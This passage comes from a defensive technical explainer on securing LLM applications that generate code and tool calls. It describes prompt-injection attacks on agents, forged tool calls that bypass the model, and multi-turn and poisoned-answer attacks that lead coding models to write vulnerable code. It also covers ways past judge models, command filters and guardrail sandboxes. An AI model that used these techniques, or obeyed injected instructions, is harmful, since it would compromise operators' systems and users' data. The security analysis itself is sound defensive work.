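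A judge also needs enough context to interpret a request, including the earlier messages, any documents that the main model will read, and the action that the application is about to take. If it sits after the code-generation step, it needs the complete code. Agents that rely on a model to approve each action need still more context, as the cases of hostile files and web pages will show. But more context also gives an attacker more places to put text and makes an attack easier for the judge to miss. The application should set a size limit and reject anything longer, because silently truncating it would leave part of the code unchecked. Cloudflare recommends removing comments from the judge's copy of the code and replacing variable names with neutral ones. It also advises asking about specific dangers instead of whether the code is abusive. For the sales assistant, "does this code contact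 another machine?" would be better than "is this code safe?".

If the judge and the main model are different models, the same wording is less likely to mislead both. The benefit is hard to predict because models from different developers still share weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tuned attack text against one open-weight judge, and the text also affected eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, though the attack delayed verdicts and was not designed to change them. An operator can measure the overlap by collecting attacks that succeed against the main model and counting how many the judge also misses.

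Retraining has to continue for as long as the judge is in use. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes such a cycle for OpenAI's browsing agent. Automated attackers search for weaknesses, and when they find a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent's model against it and strengthens the agent's surrounding monitoring. The same cycle would work for a judge. After the experience with Omni-Judge, an operator should leave some types of attack out of the training set and test the judge on them, along with a large sample of legitimate requests. Many operators rent a judge they can't retrain, but they can still run the tests. Help Net Security quotes Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, who wants a fixed set of attacks to run automatically whenever a team changes a model or a prompt.

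The system should block a request if the judge doesn't return a valid verdict. Attackers can make a judge slow or unavailable, for example with text that triggers an extremely long analysis. Zhou and colleagues tested a shopping agent whose judge had 30 seconds to review each action. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent submitted a payment that no judge had reviewed. When the system blocked actions after a timeout, it stopped 34 of 55, and the agent completed three of its ten tasks instead of the usual five. In the researchers' view, the attacker wins either way. But for an application that runs code, an interrupted service is usually much easier to recover from than a stranger's program running on the server.

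Blocking also must not disrupt the service too much, or operators will switch it off. Limits on each user's requests and on the judge's time can stop one attacker from holding up everyone else, and the sales assistant can still offer a few prewritten charts that need no generated code. Developers should also check what a rented filter does when it fails. In October 2024, if Microsoft's filter was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered, and only an error message in the response showed that this had happened. An application that didn't look for that message would have treated the unchecked text as approved. In Cloudflare's test, two of the flagship models sometimes answered the most heavily commented scripts with garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. An application that blocks only on the word "malicious" would have let those scripts through.

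## What goes wrong where the SDK hands data between model and program?

After a judge model allows a request, the SDK turns the main model's text into values and actions that ordinary code can use. Several flaws that vendors rated high or critical in 2026 arose at this step. Some let a value that an outsider had influenced become part of a command or program. Others let an outsider trigger a tool call that no model had made, so the developer's instructions and the model's refusals never applied.

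### What a schema checks

An SDK fills named fields and reads tool calls out of the model's reply. It also stores the message history, because a model keeps nothing between calls and has to receive the conversation again each time. Many SDKs also insert values into templates for queries, commands or programs.

For fields and tool calls, developers usually write a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each may hold. The SDK rejects an answer that lacks a required field or has text where a number belongs. This catches many accidental errors by models. But a value that fits the schema can still be dangerous to the component that receives it, or come from someone who was not authorized to supply it.

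Suppose the sales assistant has a field called `chart_type`, which its developer declared as free text. The program puts the value into a template, `df.plot(kind="...")`, and runs the result. This works for "line", but the schema also accepts "something cheerful", which gives the employee an error. Because the schema allows any text, it would also accept a paragraph of instructions or a piece of program code.

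The developer then replaces free text with a fixed list of three values: line, bar and pie.

| Value that arrives in `chart_type` | Declared as free text | Declared as a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| "line", chosen by the model | accepted | accepted |
| "something cheerful" | accepted, then causes an error | rejected |
| A paragraph of instructions | accepted | rejected |
| "line", sent by an outsider with no model involved | accepted | accepted |

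The list also makes the template unnecessary. The program can look up "line" in a small table of prewritten drawing functions and call the matching one, so the value never becomes part of the code.

The program has to enforce the list itself. SDKs commonly also send the schema to the model, which makes a correct answer more likely, and some model services force the answer to fit the schema. But neither measure covers a value that reaches the program by another route.

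The table's last row shows that the list doesn't control who chose "line". That hardly matters for a chart, but it would matter a great deal if the field named a tool that deletes files.

### Values that became code in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Exploiting either one began with a prompt injection that influenced the arguments of a tool call. The model turned language into structured calls, as designed, but the framework trusted the result too much.

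The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search feature, and the researchers demonstrated it with a small hotel finder. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model makes a tool call with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that value into a line of Python that compares it with each hotel's city, then evaluated the line as code. The city field was supposed to hold text, but nothing ensured that the framework treated that text only as a name, so Python code placed there could run. With one prompt, the researchers started the calculator program on the machine running the agent. An attacker could start a harmful program the same way.

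The framework's developers tried to guard against the danger by checking the finished line for forbidden names and running it without Python's built-in functions, but the researchers got past both measures.

An agent was exposed if an attacker could get text to its model and if its search plugin used the framework's in-memory store with the default settings. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw with much stricter checks, including lists of the constructs and functions that a search condition may contain. From Microsoft's description, the condition still appears to be a piece of code that the framework evaluates. For a simple search, a developer can avoid evaluation altogether:

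`[hotel for hotel in hotels if hotel.city == city]`

The developer wrote this comparison in advance, and Python treats whatever `city` holds as a value to compare, so a hostile string would match no hotels. This approach is less flexible, although a framework can offer further comparisons, such as "cheaper than", as separate functions.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a file-copying helper function rather than an evaluated string. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs Python in a sandbox hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The plugin's helper functions run on the host, the machine where the agent runs, and copy files between the host and the sandbox. In the .NET version of the SDK, someone had accidentally given the download helper a label that made it available to the model as a tool. The model could then choose where on the host the file went, and the helper didn't check the location.

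An attacker who could steer the model could therefore copy a file from the sandbox to a location where Windows would later run it. The application had given the model a way to move files out of the sandbox, so the attack didn't need to break the sandbox's isolation. The upload helper had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make the model copy credentials into the sandbox.

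Version 1.71.0 of the .NET SDK removes the label, so the model can no longer call the download helper. It also checks the destination when a developer's own code calls the helper. The protection for uploads is off unless a developer switches it on.

Updating doesn't show whether someone exploited a flaw beforehand. Microsoft advises operators to work out how long they ran a vulnerable version, then search the records from that period for signs of an attack, such as an agent process starting a command shell.

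### Package names, templates and web addresses

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to fix the same kind of weakness twice in one function of its SDK for AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. The function, `install_packages()`, puts the names of Python packages into an installation command and runs it in a sandbox. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), published in June, the function screened the names with an incomplete list of forbidden content, which crafted names could get past. Version 1.18.1 fixed a further problem in the function. AWS advises anyone who can't upgrade not to pass the function untrusted or model-generated input. An application that must accept such input should check the names against the strict naming rules of PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. Because those rules define the form of a valid name, developers don't have to anticipate every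 kind of dangerous content.

A template can cause the same problem even when no model is involved. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes a flaw in a command-line tool that imports an existing agent by generating a Python source file. The tool copied a text field, meant for instructions to a collaborating agent, into that file without properly escaping quotation marks. Another authenticated user of the same AWS account could therefore insert code into a colleague's program by editing that field.

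In OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, the dangerous value was a web address. OpenCode can connect to servers that offer extra tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Signing in to one of these servers can involve an address that the server supplies. On Windows and the Linux environment that runs inside it, a library OpenCode used passed this address to the PowerShell command shell without quoting it correctly. PowerShell could run part of the address as a command, so a hostile server could run code on the developer's machine during sign-in.

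Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Pillar Security told OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, about the flaw at the end of August 2026 and published it on 19 October. The flaw affects versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Anomaly fixed it in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, without a CVE number or an advisory. Automated scanners rely on published entries, so operators should check the version themselves. Pillar itself assigned the 9.8 severity score that accompanied the disclosure.

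The fix had two parts, one like a schema and the other like a safe interface. Anomaly added a check on the address's scheme, the part at the start such as "https". Pillar's researchers say this check alone would not have stopped the attack, because a valid https address could carry the command. The essential part was an update to the library, which now quotes the address so that PowerShell treats it as data.

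Anomaly said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", meaning that its security design does not try to defend against them. One argument for this position is that developers choose which servers to connect to, and a server whose tools the agent uses can already do a lot of harm. But agreeing to use a service does not mean agreeing to let it run programs on one's own machine, and in this flaw the damage came during sign-in, before the agent had used any of the server's tools. Since Anomaly did fix the flaw, its position matters more to whether it should have warned users than to whether it should have acted. It made the fix silently, so users on older versions had no reason to update quickly.

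### Keeping values as values

These cases call for an interface that receives the fixed instruction and the changing value separately. Programmers call it a parameterised interface, and databases have offered one for decades. If the sales assistant needs the total for one region, the developer can write:

`db.execute("SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = ?", [region])`

The question mark reserves a place for the region, and the database does not interpret the value as part of the query. If a region name contains SQL, the database treats it as a name and finds no matching rows. Similarly, operating systems let a program start another program with a list of separate arguments, without using a command shell. Pillar's researchers recommend this method for untrusted addresses.

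Arguments passed separately still need checking, because the receiving program may treat some of them as options that change its behaviour. Package names need a strict format as well for this reason. A placeholder in a database query usually can't stand for a table or column name, so those names should come from a fixed list. The developer can require dates to be real and quantities to fall within a range, and convert the text before using it. The program should never evaluate a string as code just to compare values or do a calculation.

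No parameterised interface exists for a language model, which is why the data variable in NVIDIA's workflow needed a fixed list of permitted contents.

Developers should also expose as few functions to the model as the product needs. The sales assistant might offer functions for monthly totals and regional comparisons, but nothing that accepts a file path. Semantic Kernel's download helper was exposed by accident, so the design documents would not have mentioned it. For this reason, developers should inspect the list of tools that the running application sends to the model. Microsoft says "your LLM is not a security boundary," so it treats every argument that a model can influence as input from an attacker.

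If the product is meant to run Python that the model writes, these measures protect everything around the program but cannot make the program itself safe.

### Tool calls that no model made

Most of the attacks so far have had to steer a model. At Black Hat in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented findings, named CoreBreak, that showed an attacker could bypass the model entirely. Normally an SDK runs a tool only after the model returns a tool call. In products from AWS, Google and Vercel, the step that ran the tool did not properly check that the call came from the model.

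Two of the three vendors' SDKs could be attacked through the message history. An SDK stores tool calls in the history alongside ordinary messages and reads them back later. In Pydantic AI, a Python library that handles history in the usual way, a developer continues a conversation by passing the stored messages to the next run. Pydantic notes that if there are any stored messages, the library does not generate a new system prompt, the text that holds the developer's standing instructions. The message history can therefore contain those instructions as well as the conversation, so an application has to control who writes it.

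AWS's flaw was in the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs the loop between a model and its tools. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the service could run the named tool without calling the model. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), this affected only tools that the customer had configured, though the risk was greater if those tools included a shell. The service now rejects tool calls that a caller places in the last message.

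The flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework, affected approvals. According to its documentation, ADK can pause a tool until a person or a supervising system confirms the action. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that when the confirmation came back, ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required confirmation, or that the arguments matched those in the original call. If a manager approved an export of one region's totals, an attacker who could alter the session history might use a forged approval to export the customer list. The approval record alone could not prove that the manager had seen the action that ran.

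Two packages from Vercel, a company that provides tools for building web applications, had a flaw in how they connect its AI SDK to coding agents. The agent works in a sandbox, and a relay lets it call selected tools on the host. The relay trusted any process whose starting command contained the path of an approved helper script. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency, could call the host's tools without any corresponding call from the model. Depending on the tools, an attacker who already had code running in the sandbox could look up secrets or deploy software outside it.

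| Product | CVE | Severity | What the attacker needs first | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | An account allowed to call the harness | On AWS's servers by 31 July 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | A way to add or change events in the session history | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel `harness-codex` | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Untrusted code in a Linux sandbox, during a session with at least one host tool | Version 1.0.29 |
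| Vercel `harness-opencode` | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | The same as for `harness-codex` | Version 1.0.28 |

The AWS score comes from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). The ADK version comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), which lists all earlier releases as affected. The NVD entry for Vercel's Codex package mistakenly gives the name of Vercel's OpenCode package.

The scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters most to a given operator, because they depend on assumptions about access. Google's rating assumes that the attacker needs no privileges. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, an analysis that AI models drafted and a person reviewed, whether this is true depends on how the developer built the application. A user can edit the session history if a web page sends it back with every request, but if only the application can write to the history, an outsider has to break something else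 first. *CoreBreak* found no public evidence that anyone had used the four flaws in an attack.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) records a later flaw, with a severity score of 10, in ADK versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.7.0, so version 2.5.0 is no longer recent enough. An attacker without an account could run code through ADK's web interface with a crafted replay of a test session, if the testing tool pytest was installed. Here too, stored session data led to code execution, and the list of forbidden modules was incomplete.

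OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026), published in January, describes an earlier flaw in OpenCode, which automatically started a server on the developer's machine that ran commands without authenticating the sender. OpenCode's maintainers have since fixed this. The CoreBreak flaws are harder to spot in a review because every product had some form of authentication or approval. The products lacked a later check between a caller's permission to use the agent and the agent's permission to use a particular tool.

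### When the vendor calls it intended behaviour

An agent should sometimes run a tool call that it finds at the end of a message history. It may have stopped after the model requested a tool but before the tool ran, perhaps because it was waiting for approval or because a server restarted. When the agent resumes, it should carry out the stored request, because asking the model again would cost money and might produce a different request from the one somebody approved.

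*Trusted Message History* states that agents built with the open-source Strands Agents SDK, which underlies AWS's harness, treat their message history as trusted input. In the Python version, the agent runs a tool call in the latest message without first calling the model. The maintainers present this as a property that developers must design around, and it was still in the code in early August 2026, according to trackr.live. AWS's fix to its managed harness doesn't change this behavior in applications built directly on Strands.

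AWS's *Security and access controls* similarly states that anyone who passes the login and permission checks can reach the tools on the harness, and that customers are responsible for checking these callers' input. It compares the harness with other AWS services that accept data from authorised callers. For AgentCore Runtime, the lower-level service for customers who bring their own agent code, AWS provides no server-side protection against caller-supplied tool calls.

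This position is reasonable if the caller is the customer's own application and every caller may use every tool. An attacker then gains little by skipping the model, because they could have asked for the same action openly. It is not reasonable if the developer relied on the model to block unacceptable actions. For example, a customer-service agent might have a refund tool and an instruction to refund no more than £50. A user may talk to the agent but not choose the amount, and the instruction has no effect if the request never reaches the model.

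A vendor can't tell from outside which of these arrangements a customer has built, but it can choose a safer default. AWS did so for the harness, although it described input checks as the customer's job. The default is likely to matter more than the warning, because many developers will pass a request's contents straight to the SDK without realising that a "message" can contain an action.

If an application accepts only typed questions, its server should require the user's message to be a plain string, reject anything structured, and build the history from its own records. Strands offers code for removing tool calls from the end of an untrusted history, but warns that removing one can leave another at the end. Rejecting the whole request is less error-prone.

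Even then, forged tool results can do harm. If an outsider can insert a false message that an identity check succeeded, the model may respond by making a genuine tool call. When a function runs in the customer's application, the AgentCore harness accepts its result only if it matches a call that the model made and the service stored. AWS also advises customers to remove or restrict other fields that callers might set, including the model's address and the source of extra instructions and scripts.

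### Binding a tool call to the model's turn

A stronger fix is for the component that runs tools to verify where each call came from. Suppose the model in the sales assistant calls a tool to get monthly totals for the northern region. The SDK stores the tool's name, the exact arguments, the session and the user in a place that callers can't write to, and gives the record a random identifier and a short lifetime. Before running the tool, the program finds the record, checks that the call matches it and marks it as used. A call fails if it has no record or if its record has already been used. If a person has to approve the call, the approval refers to that record, so nobody can change the arguments afterwards.

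Vercel's fixes work much like this. According to NVD, the relay now requires a short-lived, one-time authorisation that matches the tool's name and input to an event it observed from the model. AWS's narrower fix blocks caller-supplied tool calls in the final message. Both close the published attack route, but Vercel's would also stop a forged call that arrived by another route, provided the attacker couldn't tamper with the component that observes the model.

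Such a record proves that a model made the call, but not that the call is harmless. Both Semantic Kernel attacks used genuine tool calls from a model that had followed injected instructions, so an origin check would have allowed them. The program must therefore also check whether this user may perform this action with these arguments, using the user's permissions and not the agent's. In the refund example, that check should include the £50 limit.

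Redpanda's *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent* (2026) reports that the researchers recommend combining these measures: rejecting tool calls written by callers, authorising each action when it runs, reducing the authority that agents inherit, and binding each call to the model event behind it. Redpanda, which sells a product that enforces permissions outside the agent, also reports 3,621 trials across four models. Agents guarded only by written rules leaked protected data or took forbidden actions in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% behind its product. The company was testing its own design, and the trials used prompt injection rather than forged tool calls, so the figures can't show how well other systems would do. An advantage for external enforcement is plausible, because the result of a permission check doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is.

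Operators can safely test for the missing origin check by sending their own system a request that contains a call to a nonexistent tool, then confirming that the application rejected it and that its logs show no attempt to run anything. This test is especially useful for AWS's fix, which has no version number to check. trackr.live also suggests an alert for any tool that runs without an earlier model call in the same turn. The operator first has to make sure the logs are complete, because a lost record of a model call would look the same as an attack.

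## Can generated code be checked before it runs?

Two safeguards can stop a hostile program before an application runs it. The model can refuse to write the program, or a static filter can reject the finished code. Refusal depends on how the request looks to the model, so it works best against attackers who ask openly. A filter applies the same rules however the attacker words the request, but it has to predict what a program will do from its text, and no method can do that for every program.

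### Harm spread over several messages

Training a model to refuse harmful coding requests is difficult because honest programmers ask for many of the same things as attackers. A function that runs whatever command a user types could belong in an administrator's tool, or it could give a stranger control of a server. Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, as they can with judge models.

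In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker that uses several messages to lead a coding model into writing code with a known type of security weakness. To train it, they had GPT-4o attack a small Llama model protected by a guardrail, with 20 attempts per task and up to five turns per attempt. They collected 2,098 successful conversations and trained a smaller model to imitate them. During an attack, this model could also look up tactics that had turned earlier failures into successes.

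The test used 170 programming tasks covering 43 types of weakness. An attack counted as successful if Amazon CodeGuru, a commercial code scanner, found a weakness in at least one of the coding model's replies. The table shows the success rates.

| Coding model | Direct request | RedCoder, no guardrail | RedCoder, guardrail reads one exchange at a time | RedCoder, guardrail reads the whole conversation |
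|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 20.2% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 23.5% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.7% | 65.3% | 64.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9.4% | 40.0% | not tested | not tested |

The last two columns show results for the same guardrail model. It made almost no difference when it read one exchange at a time, because few exchanges looked hostile on their own. Reading the whole conversation helped a lot for two of the coding models but only a little for Qwen. The researchers had trained the guardrail on conversations from their own attack, so the results in the last column are probably better than they would be against an unfamiliar attacker.

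These percentages are for vulnerable code. The test doesn't measure how often a model would write hostile code, such as a program that steals passwords. A vulnerable program does what its author wanted but leaves an opening for someone else to exploit. A developer using a coding assistant may build that opening into a product, but the sales assistant runs each program once on one table, so a weakness there matters mainly if an attacker wrote some of the text in the table.

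### A correct answer that leads to a faulty program

Coding assistants often look up solutions online because their models don't know about every recent problem. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this with a method called HACKODE. The attacker posts a correct solution on a site such as Stack Overflow and includes characters that look meaningless to a person. An assistant that consults the solution then writes a version with a flaw the attacker chose.

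The researchers tested 35 real questions on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, CodeLlama-7B and StarChat2-15B. The attack succeeded 84.29% of the time on average, and 75.92% against one real application. One of the flaws made a program write past the end of its reserved memory. In the researchers' example, the flawed code differed from the correct code only by an extra 1 in a size calculation.

Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers almost no protection against this attack, because nobody asks the model for anything harmful. A static filter that forbids opening files or starting programs would also let the code through, because the code does neither. A scanner that looks for programming errors is more likely to catch it.

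The researchers assumed the assistant ran on an open-weight model or a modified version of one, so the attacker could search for effective characters on a private copy. The result therefore provides little evidence about assistants built on closed models.

### Refusal in newer models

The models in both studies were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and developers have since released much stronger ones. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested seven models in April 2026, including some recent flagships. They tested tool calls rather than code. A concert-ticket assistant could fetch web addresses, and a user told it to fetch one that only the company's own server could reach. They tried four versions of this attack, with ten trials of each.

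| Model | Successful attacks out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |

The choice of model clearly matters, but the zero success rates are weaker evidence of resistance than they appear. The ten trials of each attack took place in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, so ten refusals in a row aren't ten independent results. The researchers also didn't refine their prompts against the models that resisted, which a determined attacker would do.

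They then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. Every direct attack failed. But an instruction hidden in a customer review succeeded in all ten trials on Llama, up from six, while its successes on GPT-oss fell from five to none. The list was only text for the model to follow, and the program that fetched the addresses did not enforce it.

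Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, reports a similar weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model reliably refused a direct instruction to run a destructive command, but issued the same command when it appeared to be a routine step in a software project.

Forcing a model's answers into a fixed format can also weaken its refusals, so the format should include a way to decline.

### What static filters check

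Static filters differ in how closely they analyze the code. The simplest are blocklists, which search the text for forbidden words or patterns. Suppose the sales assistant's blocklist includes "delete". It will reject a harmless chart titled "Deleted orders" and accept any dangerous operation missing from the list.

Unlike a denylist, an allowlist rejects everything that isn't on it. If the author forgets something, an honest user usually gets an error, which is much safer than letting dangerous code through. The author still has to know what each approved item can do. The sanitiser in NVIDIA's PandasAI case failed partly because an approved library gave access to much more than data analysis.

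A syntax-tree check first breaks the program into its grammatical parts, as the interpreter does. For example, it can tell that this line calls a function named `sum` on the `amount` column:

`df["amount"].sum()`

The check can also identify "Deleted orders" as only a chart title. It has more trouble with `df[choice].sum()`, where the program reads `choice` from the table. The syntax tree shows that the program will add up a column, but not which one.

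A restricted interpreter runs a reduced version of the language and checks sensitive operations when the program attempts them. These checks can use values that didn't exist when a static filter read the code. The interpreter's weak point is whatever the developer makes available inside it.

| Type of check | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbidden words or patterns | Dangerous operations that aren't on the list or don't appear by name in the text |
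| Allowlist | Whether each library, function or command is approved | What an approved item can do or give access to |
| Syntax-tree check | The program's structure, including the functions it calls | Values that the program works out while running |
| Restricted interpreter | Sensitive operations as the program attempts them | Abilities that come with an approved library or object |

These checks work better together. Adversa tested one coding agent's command filter on 13 cases. The filter let 8 through with only a blocklist, and 2 of the same 13 with both a blocklist and an allowlist.

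### Why no filter can predict every program

Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could read any program and say whether it would ever delete the customer table. Take another program, P, that never touches the table, and write a new one:

```
run P
delete the customer table
```

The new program deletes the table if P finishes but never reaches the second line if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P ever finishes. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what a program does.

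*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies these results to language models. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some procedure can always decide which outputs the policy forbids. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, so a blocklist can enforce it perfectly, but enforcing it is not the same as preventing harm. No procedure can always decide whether a program performs a harmful action, so any filter that blocks all programs that do so must also block infinitely many harmless ones. The paper is a preprint, but this part follows from long-established theorems.

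The theorem doesn't rule out useful filters. It doesn't determine how often a filter will make a mistake, and a filter can avoid missing attacks if its users accept more false alarms. For outputs up to a fixed length, a perfect filter exists in principle because there are only finitely many outputs to classify, but no general method can construct one for every length.

A low average error rate is still weak comfort when some users are attackers. Suppose a share α of requests comes from attackers, each of these gets past the filter with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per request is then at least:

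`α × σ × λ`

If 10 of the sales assistant's 10,000 daily requests are hostile, α is 0.001. If 2% of those get past the filter and each success costs £100,000, the expected loss is £2 per request, or £20,000 a day. If the filter raises no false alarms, it would still classify about 99.998% of requests correctly.

Checking generated code becomes easy if the language is small enough. If the model can only choose a calculation (total, average or count), a grouping (month or region) and a type of chart (line, bar or pie), there are 18 possible programs, and the developer could run all of them before launch. A larger language can also be safe to check if the checker can work out, from the text of any program in it, the maximum number of steps the program will take before it stops. Rules about layout don't help. For example, requiring the model to put its Python inside a function called `make_chart`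 doesn't limit what the code can do.

It can also be easier to check actions while a program runs. A monitor can stop a program when it tries to open a network connection, without having to predict whether it ever will. Amer and colleagues show that this works perfectly if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one. It works less well when the action is ordinary and the harm is in the content, such as when a program saves a file that another program will later run.

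### Command filters that misread the shell

Many coding agents run commands in bash, a command shell. Before running a command, bash rewrites it. In `cp report.csv $HOME`, for example, it replaces `$HOME` with the location of the user's home folder. A filter that reads the original text therefore checks a different command from the one that runs.

Adversa found that this old problem affects many current agents. After getting past the command filter in one open-source agent, Adversa's researchers examined ten other popular agents, chosen in May 2026. They tested the filters directly, then tried attacks on the complete agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. Lead researcher Omer Ben Simon says in SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* that only one of the 11 agents closes the gap.

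The ten did not all have a faulty filter. Three had no filter, and two relied on a sandbox.

| Protection | Agents | What Adversa found |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the raw text | 3 | Almost every test command got through |
| Filter that splits the command into parts first | 2 | A few got through: 2 of 13 in one agent and 4 of 18 in the other |
| A person's approval, with no filter | 3 | No protection once automatic approval is on |
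| Sandbox | 2 | Effective by default, but no protection once the user turns it off |
| Continue's five-step check | 1 | None of 21 test commands could run without a person's permission |

One of the three text filters had a longer blocklist, with 30 patterns, but Adversa still got past it with every method it tried. Splitting the command into parts helped more, but the two agents that did this still approved some ordinary tools without accounting for options that make them destructive.

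Continue, a coding assistant, was the only agent whose check was not bypassed. It first splits the command the way the shell will. It then looks for values that the shell will fill in later, examines any commands nested inside the main one, and checks whether the command passes text to an interpreter. Finally, it compares the command with a list of known destructive ones. Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could build a similar check in two days.

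Adversa calls this design sound but says two gaps remain. The check blocks only the worst commands and asks the user about other suspicious ones. In Adversa's live test, Continue's default mode blocked or asked about all 24 commands. The command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and only the six on the destructive list stayed blocked.

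If nobody is available to approve commands, an application should therefore treat "ask" as "block". Continue's check prompts for approval on many harmless commands, so this would make it much stricter than in normal use. Adversa reports several unnecessary prompts per session and notes that they lead people to turn on automatic approval.

An attack on any of these agents also required the model to issue the harmful command while automatic execution was on or the sandbox was off. According to Adversa, automated build systems commonly run agents this way because nobody is there to answer a prompt. In Aider, one of the agents tested, a settings file in a malicious project could turn on automatic execution without the user choosing it, then run the attacker's command once the user accepted a first edit.

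### Guardrails and evaluators that ran code

In two other products, the code ran inside a feature for evaluating a model's output. Agenta, an open-source platform for developing language-model applications, let users write Python to score a model's answers. The platform ran this code inside its own server process and used a tool called RestrictedPython to limit what the code could do. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026), Agenta's developers had wrongly allowed this code to use numpy, a large library for numerical work. A logged-in user could use numpy to reach operating-system functions and run any code on the server.

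The flaw has a severity score of 9.9. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026) includes CISA's assessment that a working demonstration existed and that a successful attack would give the attacker total control. Agenta version 0.48.1 fixed the flaw by removing numpy from the allowlist, and version 0.60 replaced RestrictedPython with a different way of running the code.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes messages between applications and more than 100 model providers. Administrators can write their own guardrails in Python to inspect these messages, and the gateway runs that code on its own server. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two ways this feature let an attacker take over the gateway. Both fall under CVE-2026-40217.

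The first was a test page, where a blocklist searched the submitted code for forbidden patterns. Researchers at the security company X41 D-Sec got past it without writing any of the forbidden words. The second was the normal route for installing a guardrail, which didn't use the blocklist. Its developers had supplied a list of safe functions and apparently believed that the code could use nothing else. But unless a developer explicitly prevents it, Python adds its own built-in functions, including ones that open files and load other modules.

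Only administrators were supposed to be able to install guardrails. A separate flaw, CVE-2026-47101, let an ordinary user create an access key for administrator functions. Together, the two flaws let an ordinary user take control of the server. According to Obsidian, the underlying mistake was that each layer was built as if an earlier one had already done the checking.

Control of a gateway is especially valuable to an attacker because it also gives them control of the model's replies. In Obsidian's demonstration, a developer typed "hello" into Claude Code, a coding agent using the compromised gateway. The attacker replaced the model's reply with a forged tool call and altered the information given to the model that approves such calls. Claude Code then ran the attacker's command on the developer's computer. Checking that the call came from the model's reply would not have helped, because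 the attacker had written the reply.

Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. Five days later, LiteLLM's developers added permission checks and removed Python's built-in functions from the guardrail code, but attackers could still get past the blocklist. In April, the developers replaced the blocklist with RestrictedPython, the tool that Agenta's developers had moved away from. The change is a reasonable improvement, since the Agenta flaw came from the approved library and not from RestrictedPython itself, but LiteLLM's safety now depends on what its developers approve. Operators need version 1.83.14-stable or later to get all the fixes.

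### Queries and web pages

SQL is easier to check than Python because an ordinary query describes the data someone wants and doesn't need general-purpose programming. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed eight kinds of web attack that can pass through a language model, including attacks using SQL and web pages. They recommend four protections for model-written queries: a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and columns, a syntax-tree check, and a rule against destructive operations. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, also recommends read-only execution and a check on each query.

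*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends parameterised queries, which keep values separate from the SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries aren't enough when the model writes the whole query instead of supplying a value for it.

Suppose the sales assistant's model writes this query for an employee who may see only the northern region:

`SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region`

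Suppose an employee is allowed to see only some regions' totals, but a generated query asks for all of them. A syntax-tree check would pass the query because it only reads data and uses a permitted table. A read-only account would then run it, and the employee would see every region's total. To prevent this, the database has to enforce the employee's own permissions for each row. The check should also allow only functions on an approved list, because some databases have functions that can read files or start programs.

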